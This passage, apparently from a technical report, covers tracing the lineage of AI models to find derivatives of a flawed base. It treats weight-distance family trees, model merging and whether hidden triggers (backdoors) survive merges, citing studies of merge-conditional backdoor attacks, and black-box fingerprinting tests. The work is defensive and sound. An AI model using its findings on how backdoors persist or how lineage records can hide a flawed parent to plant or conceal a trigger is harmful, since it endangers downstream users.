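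Most of the tested models were direct children of a base, and the geometry suggests that the test may pick the wrong parent in deeper trees. For example, when Heron and Bittern are compared with Crane as the witness, the cosine is 0.83 at Heron and about 0 at Bittern, so the test would wrongly make Bittern the parent. This happens because Crane descends from Bittern, so Crane and Bittern lie in much the same direction from Heron. With Stork as the witness, the cosine is 0 at Heron and 0.6 at Bittern, which correctly makes Heron the parent. An investigator should therefore try several witnesses and be suspicious if the results differ.

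The test also assumes that the two models are parent and child. Distinguishing such pairs from siblings is harder. Li and colleagues did so with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ogawa and colleagues (November 2026) infer the direction of descent without reading the weights. They measure the probability each model assigns to example texts from every fine-tuning task in the family's history. A child should assign a higher probability than its parent to texts from its own task, and about the same probability to the rest. It should do better than a grandparent on at least two tasks and worse than any of its own descendants on at least one.

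Their main method found the correct parent for 74% of models when given the actual training examples, but only 56% when given similar texts instead. An investigator will usually have only similar texts. The method also requires a known root and a full list of the tasks. In the same 25 test trees, a tree built from weight distances recovered every link, but not which model in each pair was the parent, so weights are the better evidence if the investigator can get them.

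Some published "family trees" do not show descent. *LLM DNA* (2025) groups models by how similarly they behave and places the root at the midpoint of the tree. Each model is at the tip of a branch, so none appears as another's parent.

### The cost of scanning a whole hub

*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on storing models more compactly, reports 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026. That makes about 3.8 trillion pairs to compare. In the MoTHer paper, computing the distances among 10,000 simulated models took five minutes on an ordinary processor. Because the work grows with the square of the number of models, comparing the whole hub at that rate would take almost nine months, even if all the weights were already in memory.

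Someone investigating a single flawed base can instead start by comparing each model with that base once. The modelDNA tool from the previous section takes about two minutes to sample a large model. At that speed, sampling the 2.9 million repositories that existed in July 2026 would take 11 years on one machine, or four days on a thousand. The investigator then has to build a tree only for the models that match.

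Grouping models by structure and comparing only within groups reduces the work much further. The index in a safetensors file gives the shape and number format of every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix), so a program can group models before reading any weights. If the hub's models fell evenly into 1,000 groups, the 3.8 trillion comparisons would shrink to 3.8 billion. The actual saving would be smaller because so many developers build on the same few models that the groups are very uneven.

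Grouping can also split up true relatives. Pruned models and models with added layers, for instance, need a separate search. Lan and colleagues also filter by number format, which makes sense for compressing files. A search for derivatives shouldn't use this filter, because it would miss quantized copies.

Within a group, short summaries of the weights can replace most of the full comparisons. Lan and colleagues reduce each tensor to an 8-kilobyte sketch and compare sketches to estimate what share of the bits differ between two tensors. An index of the sketches finds the closest matches without checking every pair. For 2,890 models with 40 terabytes of distinct weights, the sketches took up about 6 gigabytes. Making a sketch still requires reading the whole tensor once, so this would be much easier for the hub's operator, which already has the files, than for an outsider.

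The sketches were tested on compression, not ancestry, and a tensor's closest match isn't always in the model's parent. Four tensors from one Qwen model had their best matches in four different models. The sketches are therefore a good way to shortlist relatives, but working out which model descends from which takes a further test.

### Where the trees go wrong

All these methods can assign a parent only from the models in the collection. If Bittern's owner deletes it, Crane's closest remaining relative is Heron, so the tree will show Crane as Heron's child. The error is worse if Bittern had another child, Ibis, also at a distance of 2.0 from it. If the two fine-tunes changed the weights in unrelated directions, Crane and Ibis are about 2.8 apart, closer than either is to Heron. The tree with the smallest total distance then makes one the parent of the other, and an investigator who finds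 the trigger in both may blame the wrong model for introducing it.

Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models in their atlas had disappeared from the hub. One, a repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references.

**Wrong timestamps.** According to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub began to store creation dates on 2 March 2022, and no repository has an earlier one, so the dates can't be used to order older models. A re-upload also resets the date. If Heron's developer deleted the repository and published it again in August, Heron would appear younger than its own derivatives. New weights can also appear too old, because a repository keeps its original creation date when a developer replaces the weights in it.

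A spanning tree gives each model a single parent, but a merged model has more than one. If the weights of Osprey, the merge from the first section, are closer to those of its outside parent, the tree will place it in that parent's family, and a search through Heron's descendants will miss it.

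## Merged models and their several parents

Merged models have several parents, so they don't fit into the family trees of the previous section, and a flaw can reach them through any parent. Merging also takes few resources. Arcee's *mergekit*, a toolkit that developers have used for thousands of merges, needs no training data and can run without a graphics processor. The user writes a short recipe that lists the parents, a merge method and, for most methods, a weight for each parent.

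### How the common methods work

Most merging methods calculate each weight in the merged model from the weights in the same position in its parents. Let W₁ to Wₖ be the weights of k parents, and B the weights of the base model they all come from. The difference τᵢ = Wᵢ − B is parent i's task vector, the total change that fine-tuning made to the base weights.

- Linear averaging computes W = α₁W₁ + … + αₖWₖ, where the proportions αᵢ add up to one.
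- Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation, combines two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026) gives the formula W = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] W₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] W₂, where θ is the angle between the parents' weights and t runs from 0 to 1. Developers who want to merge more than two models this way can do it in pairs.
- Task arithmetic adds scaled task vectors to the base: W = B + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₖτₖ.
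- TIES also adds task vectors, but first discards each parent's smallest changes. If parents changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction.
- DARE discards some of each parent's changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a density of 0.6, it keeps about 60% of the changes and divides them by 0.6, so the expected total stays the same.

In passthrough merging, the tool copies whole layers from one parent or another without averaging them. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes merges of Llama-2-7B with its chat version that take the input embeddings from one model and the output matrix from the other. The copied matrices are unchanged, so an investigator can identify the source of each by comparing hashes of individual matrices.

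The other methods work well only if the parents' weights are already close. According to *Model Merging* (2026), which reports experiments with 27 fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, merging is feasible only if all the parents are fine-tunes of the same base. When the weights are close, slerp is also almost the same as linear averaging. If two parents have a cosine similarity of 0.99, an even slerp gives each a coefficient of 0.501 instead of 0.5.

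### From a tree to a network

Developers often merge models that are already merges. The recipe in FredrikBL's *FlashbackMist-dare* has three fine-tuned parents. Judging by their names, two of them, Slerp-CM-mist-dpo and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.2, are merges themselves. The tagged parents of jsfs11's *RandomMergeWEIGHTEDv2-7B-DARETIES* include Monarch-7B, which is a merge of three Mistral fine-tunes. The lineage of such a model is a network in which several routes can lead from one ancestor to the same descendant.

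The search procedure for hub records described earlier still works in such a network, but to estimate how much of an ancestor remains in a merge, an investigator has to consider every route between them. For linear merges, the investigator multiplies the proportions along each route and adds the results to get the ancestor's share. For example, Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.2 has a weight of 0.3 in FlashbackMist. If it is an even merge of 14 models, as its name suggests, each of those models contributes about 2% of FlashbackMist by this route, and any that is also an ancestor of another FlashbackMist parent contributes more in total.

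### What a merge's record leaves out

mergekit generates a model card that includes the recipe and a `base_model` list. If nobody edits it, this is better documentation than most derivatives have. But users can rewrite the card, and the list may be incomplete even if they don't.

One cause is that a parent may never have been on the hub. The 2024 version of mergekit's card-writing code (Goddard, 2024) lists only Hugging Face repositories under `base_model`. It leaves out any parent loaded from a folder on the user's machine, although the folder's path still appears in the recipe. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes recipes with such a parent. They name two public models, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and a third called only "SFT-v1". Outsiders can't look up that name on the hub, and one recipe gives the model three times the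 weight of the DeepSeek parent.

A merged model's metadata can also omit the base that its parents share. The metadata on the card for mlabonne's *Monarch-7B* lists the three merged fine-tunes but not their base, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which appears in the recipe further down the page. A search of the records starting from Mistral-7B-v0.1 would reach Monarch-7B only in a later round, and only if the records of at least one of the three fine-tunes led back to Mistral-7B-v0.1.

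Investigators can fill some of these gaps by reading the recipe as well as the metadata, but a tool may not do this for them. In the Hugging Face discussion *Merge multiple sources of parent models*, XR pointed out that a tool for drawing family trees checked four places for a model's parents (the `base_model` field, the tags and two possible recipe files) and used only the first that had any. XR suggested combining them, and someone objected that the results would be redundant. They wouldn't be redundant for Monarch-7B, because its recipe adds the base model.

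A partial list of a merged model's parents can omit the flawed one. In the previous section's example, Bittern and Stork were fine-tunes of Heron, and Bittern's training data had introduced a hidden trigger. Suppose someone merges them into a model called Grebe, with 30% of Bittern and 70% of Stork, and credits only Stork. A search for all of Heron's descendants finds Grebe through Stork, but a search for Bittern's descendants, which is the one needed because the trigger came from Bittern, misses it. A blank record would have shown that something was missing, but Grebe's record looks like that of an ordinary fine-tune.

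### The chance of including a flawed parent

Suppose each of a merge's k parents has a probability p of having some flaw, independently of the others. All of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 5%, the chance rises to about 18.5% with four parents and 46% with 12. Twelve is realistic, at least in research. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) describes merges of up to 12 public fine-tunes.

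These figures are usually too high, because the parents of a merge aren't independent. They normally share a base, and if the base is flawed, every parent may have inherited the flaw. Let b be the chance that the base is flawed and f the chance that any one fine-tune adds a flaw of its own. The chance that a merge has at least one flawed parent is then

1 − (1 − b)(1 − f)ᵏ

Only the part that depends on f grows with the number of parents. The table shows three ways to divide a risk of about 5% per model.

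| Source of the risk | One fine-tune | Merge of 4 | Merge of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from fine-tuning (b = 0, f = 5%) | 5.0% | 18.5% | 46.0% |
| Some from each (b = 3%, f = 2%) | 4.9% | 10.5% | 23.9% |
| All from the shared base (b = 5%, f = 0) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Merging therefore mainly increases exposure to flaws that arose during fine-tuning. That increase will be smaller than the formula gives if the fine-tunes share an ancestor more recent than the base or were trained on the same data.

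The shared base also affects how strongly a flaw carries over. Since every parent is B + τᵢ, a linear merge is

W = B + α₁τ₁ + … + αₖτₖ

The merged model contains the base in full, whatever the proportions, but only a fraction αᵢ of each fine-tune's changes. Averaging can therefore dilute Bittern's trigger, but it does not dilute a flaw that all the parents inherited from Heron.

Merging weakens repairs in the same way. Heron-Law, from the first section, lost Heron's trigger through long fine-tuning. If someone merges it with models that still have the trigger and gives it a weight of 0.3, only 30% of the change that erased the trigger remains, and the trigger may work again. An investigator shouldn't clear a merge just because one of its parents passed a test.

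### Working out the proportions from the weights

If the merge recipe is missing, an investigator can try to reconstruct it from the weights. Similarity scores don't help much. *AttnDiff* reports that EvoLLM-JP-7B has a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with each of its three parents. But sibling fine-tunes that weren't part of the merge can score almost as high.

Bin Adil and Aamir developed a way to estimate the proportions from the samples of weights that modelDNA collects. Because the sampled positions match across models of the same shape, the sample from a linear merge is the same mixture as the full weights. If y is the merge's sample and x₀ to xₙ are those of the candidate parents, then

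y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ

The method estimates the proportions by minimizing the sum of squared errors. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an ordinary least-squares fit produces mostly noise because the candidates' samples are almost identical. They therefore require the proportions to add up to one.

The formula's proportions must sum to one because a weight that none of the fine-tunes changed has the same value in every parent and must keep that value in the merge. Task arithmetic also fits this rule if the base is included as a candidate, with a proportion of 1 minus the sum of the λs.

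Replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − … − αₙ and rearranging gives

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + αₙ(xₙ − x₀)

If x₀ is the shared base, the differences on the right are the sampled task vectors. These usually point in nearly unrelated directions, so the fit can separate them.

In the Grebe example, using the distances from the previous section, Bittern is 3.0 from Heron, Stork is 4.0 from Heron, and the two are 5.0 apart. Their task vectors are therefore at right angles, so with Heron as x₀, the fit can calculate each proportion separately. It multiplies the corresponding entries of y − x₀ and the task vector, adds up the products, and divides by the task vector's squared length. This gives 2.7 / 9 = 0.3 for Bittern and 11.2 / 16 = 0.7 for Stork. These add up to 1, so Heron's proportion is 0.

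If the investigator doesn't know about Bittern and tests only Heron and Stork, the fit still gives Stork 0.7 and assigns the remaining 0.3 to Heron. The flawed parent's share then appears to come from the sound base, and the only sign of the error is that the fitted mixture is still 0.9 away from the real Grebe.

modelDNA decides whether a model is a merge by calculating how much of the best single candidate's error the mixture removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge that someone has fine-tuned further scores about 0.4. A model that isn't a merge can score about 0.25, because an extra candidate almost always improves the fit a little, so the tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

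### Three tests on real models

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three public models whose origins they could check.

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The tool estimated overall proportions of 0.644 and 0.356, and this mixture left 78% less error than the best single parent. The tool's estimates for individual layers closely matched the published curves, with a correlation of 0.999 for the attention weights and 0.970 for the feed-forward weights. The feed-forward estimates deviated most in the first layer, where the parents are too similar for their proportions to be identified. One parent supplies all the weights in some parts of the merge, so an overall proportion of 0.356 doesn't mean that a parent has that share in every layer.

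The Monarch-7B recipe uses DARE and TIES to merge three parents with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated these weights as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with a weight near zero for the base. But the mixture removed only 21.9% of the error, so the tool labeled the result ambiguous. DARE's random deletions had added a lot of noise, and two of the parents had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987. The tool warns that it can't reliably separate two parents this similar, although its estimates were close in this case.

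AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch-7B. When the candidates were Monarch-7B and two unrelated models, the tool gave Monarch-7B a proportion of 1.000 and correctly reported a single parent. When the candidates included Monarch-7B's parents but not Monarch-7B itself, the tool divided the proportions among older ancestors and gave one of them 0.44. It didn't report a merge, but a user who looked only at the proportions could have mistaken them for the proportions used in a merge.

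According to mlabonne's model cards, AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of NeuralMonarch-7B, whose base is Monarch-7B. Bin Adil and Aamir, however, describe Monarch-7B as AlphaMonarch-7B's immediate ancestor. Even a proportion of 1.000 can therefore point to a grandparent, which would matter if NeuralMonarch-7B had introduced the flaw.

The method's main weakness is that an investigator has to suspect a merge first and then name the candidate parents. modelDNA's ordinary scan flags a possible merge only if a model matches bases from two different families, but most merges have parents from the same family. In a flaw search, a sensible list of candidates would include the flawed model, its base, its best-known siblings and any parents the uploader credits. The tool also rejects merges that change the number of layers.

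Three tests are too few to establish an error rate, particularly for small proportions. The errors for Monarch-7B were about 0.01, so an estimated proportion of 0.02 for a flawed parent would be weak evidence that the merge included it.

### Whether the flaw survives

A merged model may not inherit a parent's flaw. The clearest figures on the effect of merge weight come from a study of a harmless trait. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to give 1,024 unusual answers to particular prompts, so that its owner could recognise it. The researchers merged it with the ordinary base model or with Meta's Instruct version and counted how many of the unusual answers remained. The table gives the results for linear averaging.

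| Weight of the trained model | Answers left, merged with Instruct | Answers left, merged with base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.8 | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.9% |

Slerp gave similar results, except that fewer answers survived at low weights in merges with the base. As the weight decreases, survival falls slowly at first and then steeply between 0.5 and 0.2. Even at a weight of 0.1, 4.5% of 1,024 answers is about 46.

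Studies of hidden triggers found a similar decline, but with much more variation. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They measured how often a trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Before merging, the rate averaged 95% across five kinds of backdoor. After they averaged the model equally with one clean model trained on the same reviews, the rates ranged from 35% to 66%.

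The attack success rate depended heavily on the choice of clean model. It ranged from 24% to 99.5% when the clean model had learned from other collections of reviews, although the flawed model's weight was always 0.5. Averaging the flawed model with three such clean models reduced the rates to between 5% and 43%. These rates don't measure only the flaw's survival, because clean models also gave the attacker's answer by mistake on 4% to 41% of inputs.

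Arora and colleagues also found that the merge method mattered little. In merges of six models trained on the same reviews, the average rate was 23.1% with simple averaging and 22.8% with TIES. Training length mattered more. In one comparison, a flawed model trained for nine passes through the data kept a rate of 67.3% after averaging with a clean model trained for three.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a backdoor designed with merging in mind had a success rate of 91.67% in an even merge of two models and above 87.5% with three, but 0% with seven, when each model's weight was 0.14. This doesn't show that a weight of 0.14 is safe in general. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one flawed image classifier with nine clean ones and found that some backdoors survived. Triggers that exploited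 weaknesses already in the shared base were especially persistent, which is consistent with every merge containing the full base.

Whether a trait survives a merge depends on its type and the parent it came from, as well as on that parent's weight in the merge. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) compares two kinds of ownership mark in merges of Llama-2-7B-Chat and WizardMath-7B. Trained-in responses to secret prompts mostly survived, while statistical watermarks in the model's text mostly became undetectable. *MergePrint* (2024) reports that, in merges of the same two models, trained-in responses survived considerably better when they came from the chat model than from WizardMath.

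Flaws can also reach a merge through parts that aren't averaged, such as the tokenizer. By default, mergekit combines the vocabularies of all the parents, but a recipe can specify the tokenizer of just one. One of the recipes with the unpublished "SFT-v1" parent takes its tokenizer from the DeepSeek model. A flaw in that tokenizer could reach the merge undiluted, even though the DeepSeek model has a weight of only 0.2.

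These results can help investigators decide what to test first. A merge that takes half its weight from a flawed fine-tune is urgent. Labonne's *LlamaBarcenas-7B*, an automatically generated merge, gives one fine-tune a weight of 0.05 and another 0.5. A behaviour found only in the fine-tune weighted at 0.05 would probably have faded, but only a test of the merged model can confirm that.

### Whether merges will join all the families together

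Laufer and colleagues describe merging as "marrying families". They suggest that, as merges become more popular, nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up in a single connected component, a group in which a chain of parent–child links joins any two models. They present this as a possibility to study, not a finding, and report that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative.

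Models need a shared base to be merged, so most merges join branches of one family and are less likely to connect separate families into a single component. Even in a single component, most models wouldn't be exposed to any given flaw, because flaws pass only from parent to child. If someone merges two fine-tunes, the two are connected through their child, but neither can inherit a flaw from the other.

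Merges may well connect families that look separate only because their records are incomplete, which can help a search. If a merge's card lists one parent that descends from Heron and another with no recorded base, the second parent probably descends from Heron too, since the merge would otherwise be unlikely to work. The investigator can then compare the second parent's weights with Heron's and, if they match, add that model and its derivatives to the search.

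## Identifying ancestry from a model's answers

Many companies offer a model only through a website or an API, an interface that lets a program send queries. Outsiders can't download the model's weights to compare them with the flawed base's, but they can still ask it questions. Tests that use only the model's answers are called black-box tests.

Comparing models' answers can help identify ancestry because a derivative usually keeps many of its base model's tendencies, such as which words it tends to choose next and which questions it gets wrong. Similar answers are weaker evidence than matching weights, because two models may answer alike after learning from similar text, and two identical copies of a model may answer differently if their prompts differ.

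### Agreement on the next word

The method of Nikolić and colleagues, Model Provenance Testing, compares one word, or part of a word, at a time.

1. Collect T unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". A phrase like "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue it with "be".
2. Give each sentence to the suspect and to the base, and record the first token each produces.
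3. Compute μ, the share of sentences on which the two tokens are the same.
4. Do the same for the suspect and each of m control models. These are models of a similar kind that are not the suspect's ancestors. The results are μ₁ to μₘ.
5. Report a match only if μ is significantly higher than every one of the control figures.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. In one of the researchers' two benchmarks, pairs of pretrained models agreed on 33% of sentences on average, but two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%.

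The test for each control is a z-test, which asks whether a difference between two proportions is larger than chance would explain. If p is the average of μ and μᵢ, then

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Suppose an investigator tries 1,000 sentences on a suspect model. Its answers match those of Heron, the flawed base in the running example, on 52% of them and those of the closest control on 38%. Then z is 6.3, and a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a billion.

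Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance, so the method applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to the largest, which has to be at most 0.05. With ten controls, the first limit is 0.005. The correction is conservative, because the suspect already has to beat every control and each extra control makes a match harder.

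The 5% limit applies only to the claim that the suspect agrees with Heron more than with the controls, not to the inference that it descends from Heron. Suppose the suspect agrees with Heron on 41% of sentences and with the closest control on 38%. With 1,000 sentences, the p-value is 0.085, so the test finds no match. With 3,000 sentences and the same percentages, the p-value falls to 0.009 and the test finds a match, although similar training text could easily produce a three-point gap.

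Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks with more than 600 models from Hugging Face. The first has ten popular pretrained models of one to four billion weights and ten fine-tunes of each. The second has 57 pretrained models with under a billion weights, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known relatives. In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true derivatives that the test finds.

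| Sentences | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more sentences finds more derivatives but also flags more models that merely resemble the base. At 3,000 sentences, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. The labels for the second benchmark are uncertain because the researchers based some on model names, descriptions and similarities between weights.

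The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. If all the controls are general chatbots, any two coding models will look related. If the controls include an undeclared derivative of the base, its agreement with the suspect raises the threshold for identifying a relative, and the test misses real ones.

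Someone tracing a flaw has two advantages over the researchers. They already know the suspected parent, and they can reuse the answers from the base and the controls for every suspected derivative. When Nikolić and colleagues named one possible parent in each test, precision rose to almost 100%. But they picked the wrong parents at random, so few of them would have closely resembled the model being tested.

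### Inherited mistakes

*Stemma*, published in July 2026 by Zhang, Safronov and Martin, a different team from SELF's, relies on wrong answers. Many models give the same right answer to an exam question, so a shared right answer is weak evidence of common ancestry. A shared wrong answer that few other models give is much stronger evidence. The team chooses the questions as follows.

1. Take 3,000 random questions from MMLU, a public collection of four-option exam questions. Put each to the base four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter.
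2. Keep a question only if the base chooses the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations, and on average finds it at least as probable as any other option.
3. Put the questions to an unrelated background model. Drop any on which it chooses the base's wrong option half the time or more.
4. Rank the rest by how confident the base is and how rarely the background model agrees, and keep the top 40.

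Each remaining question's ranking score is r − 0.5b, where r is the base's average log-probability lead for its wrong option and b is the share of the background model's answers that match that option. Both are first standardised across the remaining questions, and r is then limited to the range from −2 to 2 so that a few extreme values don't dominate.

The investigator then asks the suspect the 40 questions in all four rotations. The suspect's score is the share of its 160 answers that match the base's usual mistake. The method needs only ordinary text from the suspect, but it also needs the base's probabilities for each option, which anyone can compute if the base's weights are public.

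The choice of questions strongly affects how well matching answers distinguish a related model from an unrelated one. On 40 random questions, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its own chat version 32 times and the same answer as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues assembled 56 public models in seven families of eight. They took the pretrained model and the main chat model of each family as sources and compared each source with the other 55 models. This gave 770 pairs, 98 related and 672 unrelated. Three of the families were Qwen models with similar designs and training recipes but separate origins, which made the test harder.

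Stemma's AUC was 0.967. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(related > unrelated) + ½ P(equal)

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a test separates related pairs of models from unrelated ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of related pairs that the test finds against the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly matches, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area also equals the share of comparisons between a related pair and an unrelated pair in which the test ranks the related pair higher. With 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, there are 65,856 comparisons, and the test ranked the related pair higher in roughly 63,700 of them, giving an area of about 0.97.

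AUC averages over all cutoffs, including lenient ones that nobody would use, so the detection rate at a strict cutoff is more useful for a search. At a cutoff that wrongly matched no more than 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%).

One percent of 672 pairs is fewer than seven, so that cutoff depends on a few high-scoring unrelated pairs. Six false matches in 672 would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.9% for the true rate. The real uncertainty is greater because the same 56 models recur across the pairs. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

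A high score, like a match between weights, doesn't show which model came first. Zhang and colleagues also counted siblings as related. If the flawed base is itself a fine-tune, as Bittern was, Stemma might also flag other fine-tunes of the base's parent, even though that parent is sound.

### Chat formatting

Zhang and colleagues also ran Model Provenance Testing on their 770 pairs, and its AUC was only 0.556, close to guessing, mostly because of the format of the prompts. A pretrained model continues the text it receives. Software for a chat model first wraps the text in a template that marks it as a user's message, and often adds a standing instruction about how to behave. Given the sentence about the surgeon, the pretrained model may write "operation" and the chat model may begin a polite reply. Their answers then differ even if one model is a light fine-tune of the other.

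When the researchers removed the templates and gave every model plain text, the AUC for next-word agreement rose to 0.988, higher than Stemma's 0.965 under the same conditions. But at a 1% false positive rate, next-word agreement found 81.6% of related pairs, while Stemma found 89.8%. The comparison used the raw rate of agreement without control models, so it isn't a full test of the original method.

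Next-word agreement is a good test when an investigator can run the suspect model, because the investigator can then choose the input format. The operator of a hosted chatbot usually applies the chat template before the text reaches the model. Stemma is the safer choice in that case, because its questions force the answer into one of four options, however the model phrases it.

### Other methods on one benchmark

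Researchers have proposed many other black-box tests, which differ mainly in what they measure. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench to compare them, and SELF's developers also used this benchmark. It starts from seven pretrained models and covers 13 kinds of change, from fine-tuning and merging to new system prompts. It has 149 model instances, each a set of weights together with a way of running it, so one model can count several times. Pairing each instance with 13 source models gives 1,937 test pairs.

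PhyloLM, by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, measures the distance between models by comparing their replies to the same queries. Its developers use it to infer family trees and to predict benchmark scores, which suggests that its distances reflect shared ability as well as shared descent. LLMmap sends a model eight fixed questions, then uses a trained neural network to convert the replies into a list of numbers, which it compares with those of known models.

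**Planted responses.** TRAP searches for a string of text that makes the base model give a chosen answer, such as a particular number, and then checks whether the suspect model gives the same answer. The search requires the base model's weights. In a test on four models, TRAP took about three hours, while LLMmap took 78 seconds.

**Sensitivity to changes in the question.** ZeroPrint measures how a model's answers shift when the query changes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that these shifts reveal more about the model's weights than the answers themselves do. Their proof covers only a single simplified unit of a neural network, so it motivates the claim for a whole language model but does not prove it.

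ZeroPrint takes two code-completion tasks and makes four variants of each by replacing a few words with similar ones. It sends every version 20 times, which comes to 200 queries. Another model then converts the queries and answers into vectors. If Δx is the change in a query and Δy the average change in the answer, ZeroPrint finds the matrix J that best fits

Δy ≈ J Δx

with a penalty that keeps J small, because there are far too few queries to determine it exactly. It averages J over the two tasks and computes the correlation between the suspect's matrix and the base's.

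SetPrint, by Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, uses the same idea without estimating a matrix. It swaps neighbouring letters in five words of each query and records the direction in which the answer changes. Let rᵢ be that direction for alteration i in the base and sᵢ the direction in the suspect, with averages r̄ and s̄ over all K alterations. The score is

τ = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)·(sᵢ − s̄)

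Subtracting the averages removes a model's general response to typing errors and leaves its response to each particular error. When the researchers shuffled the suspect model's changes so that they were no longer paired with the base model's, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494.

The table gives results on LeaFBench and includes, for comparison, two methods that use the models' weights. *LLM DNA* groups models by behaviour, and its entry is for a version that Han and colleagues combined with a trained classifier.

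| Method | Needs the suspect's weights | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | No | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| TRAP | No | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| ZeroPrint | No | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| SetPrint | No | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| *LLM DNA* with a classifier | No | 0.806 | 29.2% |
| HuRef | Yes | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Standard deviations by layer | Yes | 0.995 | 99.2% |

At a 1% false positive rate, every black-box method in the table misses more than half of the related pairs. AUC alone can be misleading, since the table's version of *LLM DNA* has the highest AUC of the five methods but finds fewer related pairs than SetPrint or ZeroPrint at that false positive rate.

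More queries help somewhat. With 14 variants of each task instead of four, and so 600 queries in all, ZeroPrint's AUC rose to 0.778.

Stemma's results come from a different set of models, so they don't belong in the table. Zhang and colleagues also ran two of the methods in the table, LLMmap and ZeroPrint, on their own benchmark and got similar figures (0.665 and 0.617), so Stemma's lead is unlikely to come from easier models alone. An independent test on LeaFBench would be stronger evidence.

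LeaFBench also shows that black-box tests do worse when the source is a pretrained model than when it is a chat model, probably because pretrained models give more varied answers. This is a problem because a flawed base is often a pretrained model. The tests are also less accurate when the suspect has been fine-tuned. LLMmap's AUC was 0.535 for fine-tuned models, barely better than guessing, and TRAP's was 0.619.

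### Image models

The same approach can identify the ancestors of text-to-image models. *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Ha, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the images a model returns.

1. Give detailed prompts to the suspect and to a pool of known base models.
2. Convert every image into a list of visual features with a general-purpose image model.
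3. Compare the spread of the suspect's features with that of each base, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is zero if two distributions are identical and largest if they don't overlap.
4. Use a hypothesis test to decide whether the suspect's maker trained it from scratch or fine-tuned a base in the pool, and if so, which one.

Ha and colleagues tested the method on seven widely used diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, and many fine-tunes of them. They report high accuracy, even when someone had edited the images or slightly altered the weights. They also traced the origins of models from popular online platforms.

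The method needs many images. Its code release, *Artifacts for: Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), includes 3,000 images for each of eight base models, among them Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX. Collecting that many from a paid service could be expensive.

Style is a likely source of error. A fine-tune that turns a photographic model into an anime model changes almost everything a viewer would notice. *CSF* (2026), which proposes another black-box test for image models, reports that common visual features group fine-tunes by style instead of by base. It criticises CLIP, among other feature sets, and Ha and colleagues use a variant of CLIP. Their detailed prompts and large samples may overcome the problem, but an investigator should include bases and fine-tunes in the suspect's style among the comparisons.

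### Screening 100,000 models

A false positive rate of 1% is too high for a large search. Suppose an investigator has 100,000 undeclared models, of which 1,000 descend from the flawed base. At Stemma's rates, the test would flag 878 of the 1,000 and miss 122. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,000, or 990 models. Only 47% of the 1,868 flagged models would descend from the flawed base.

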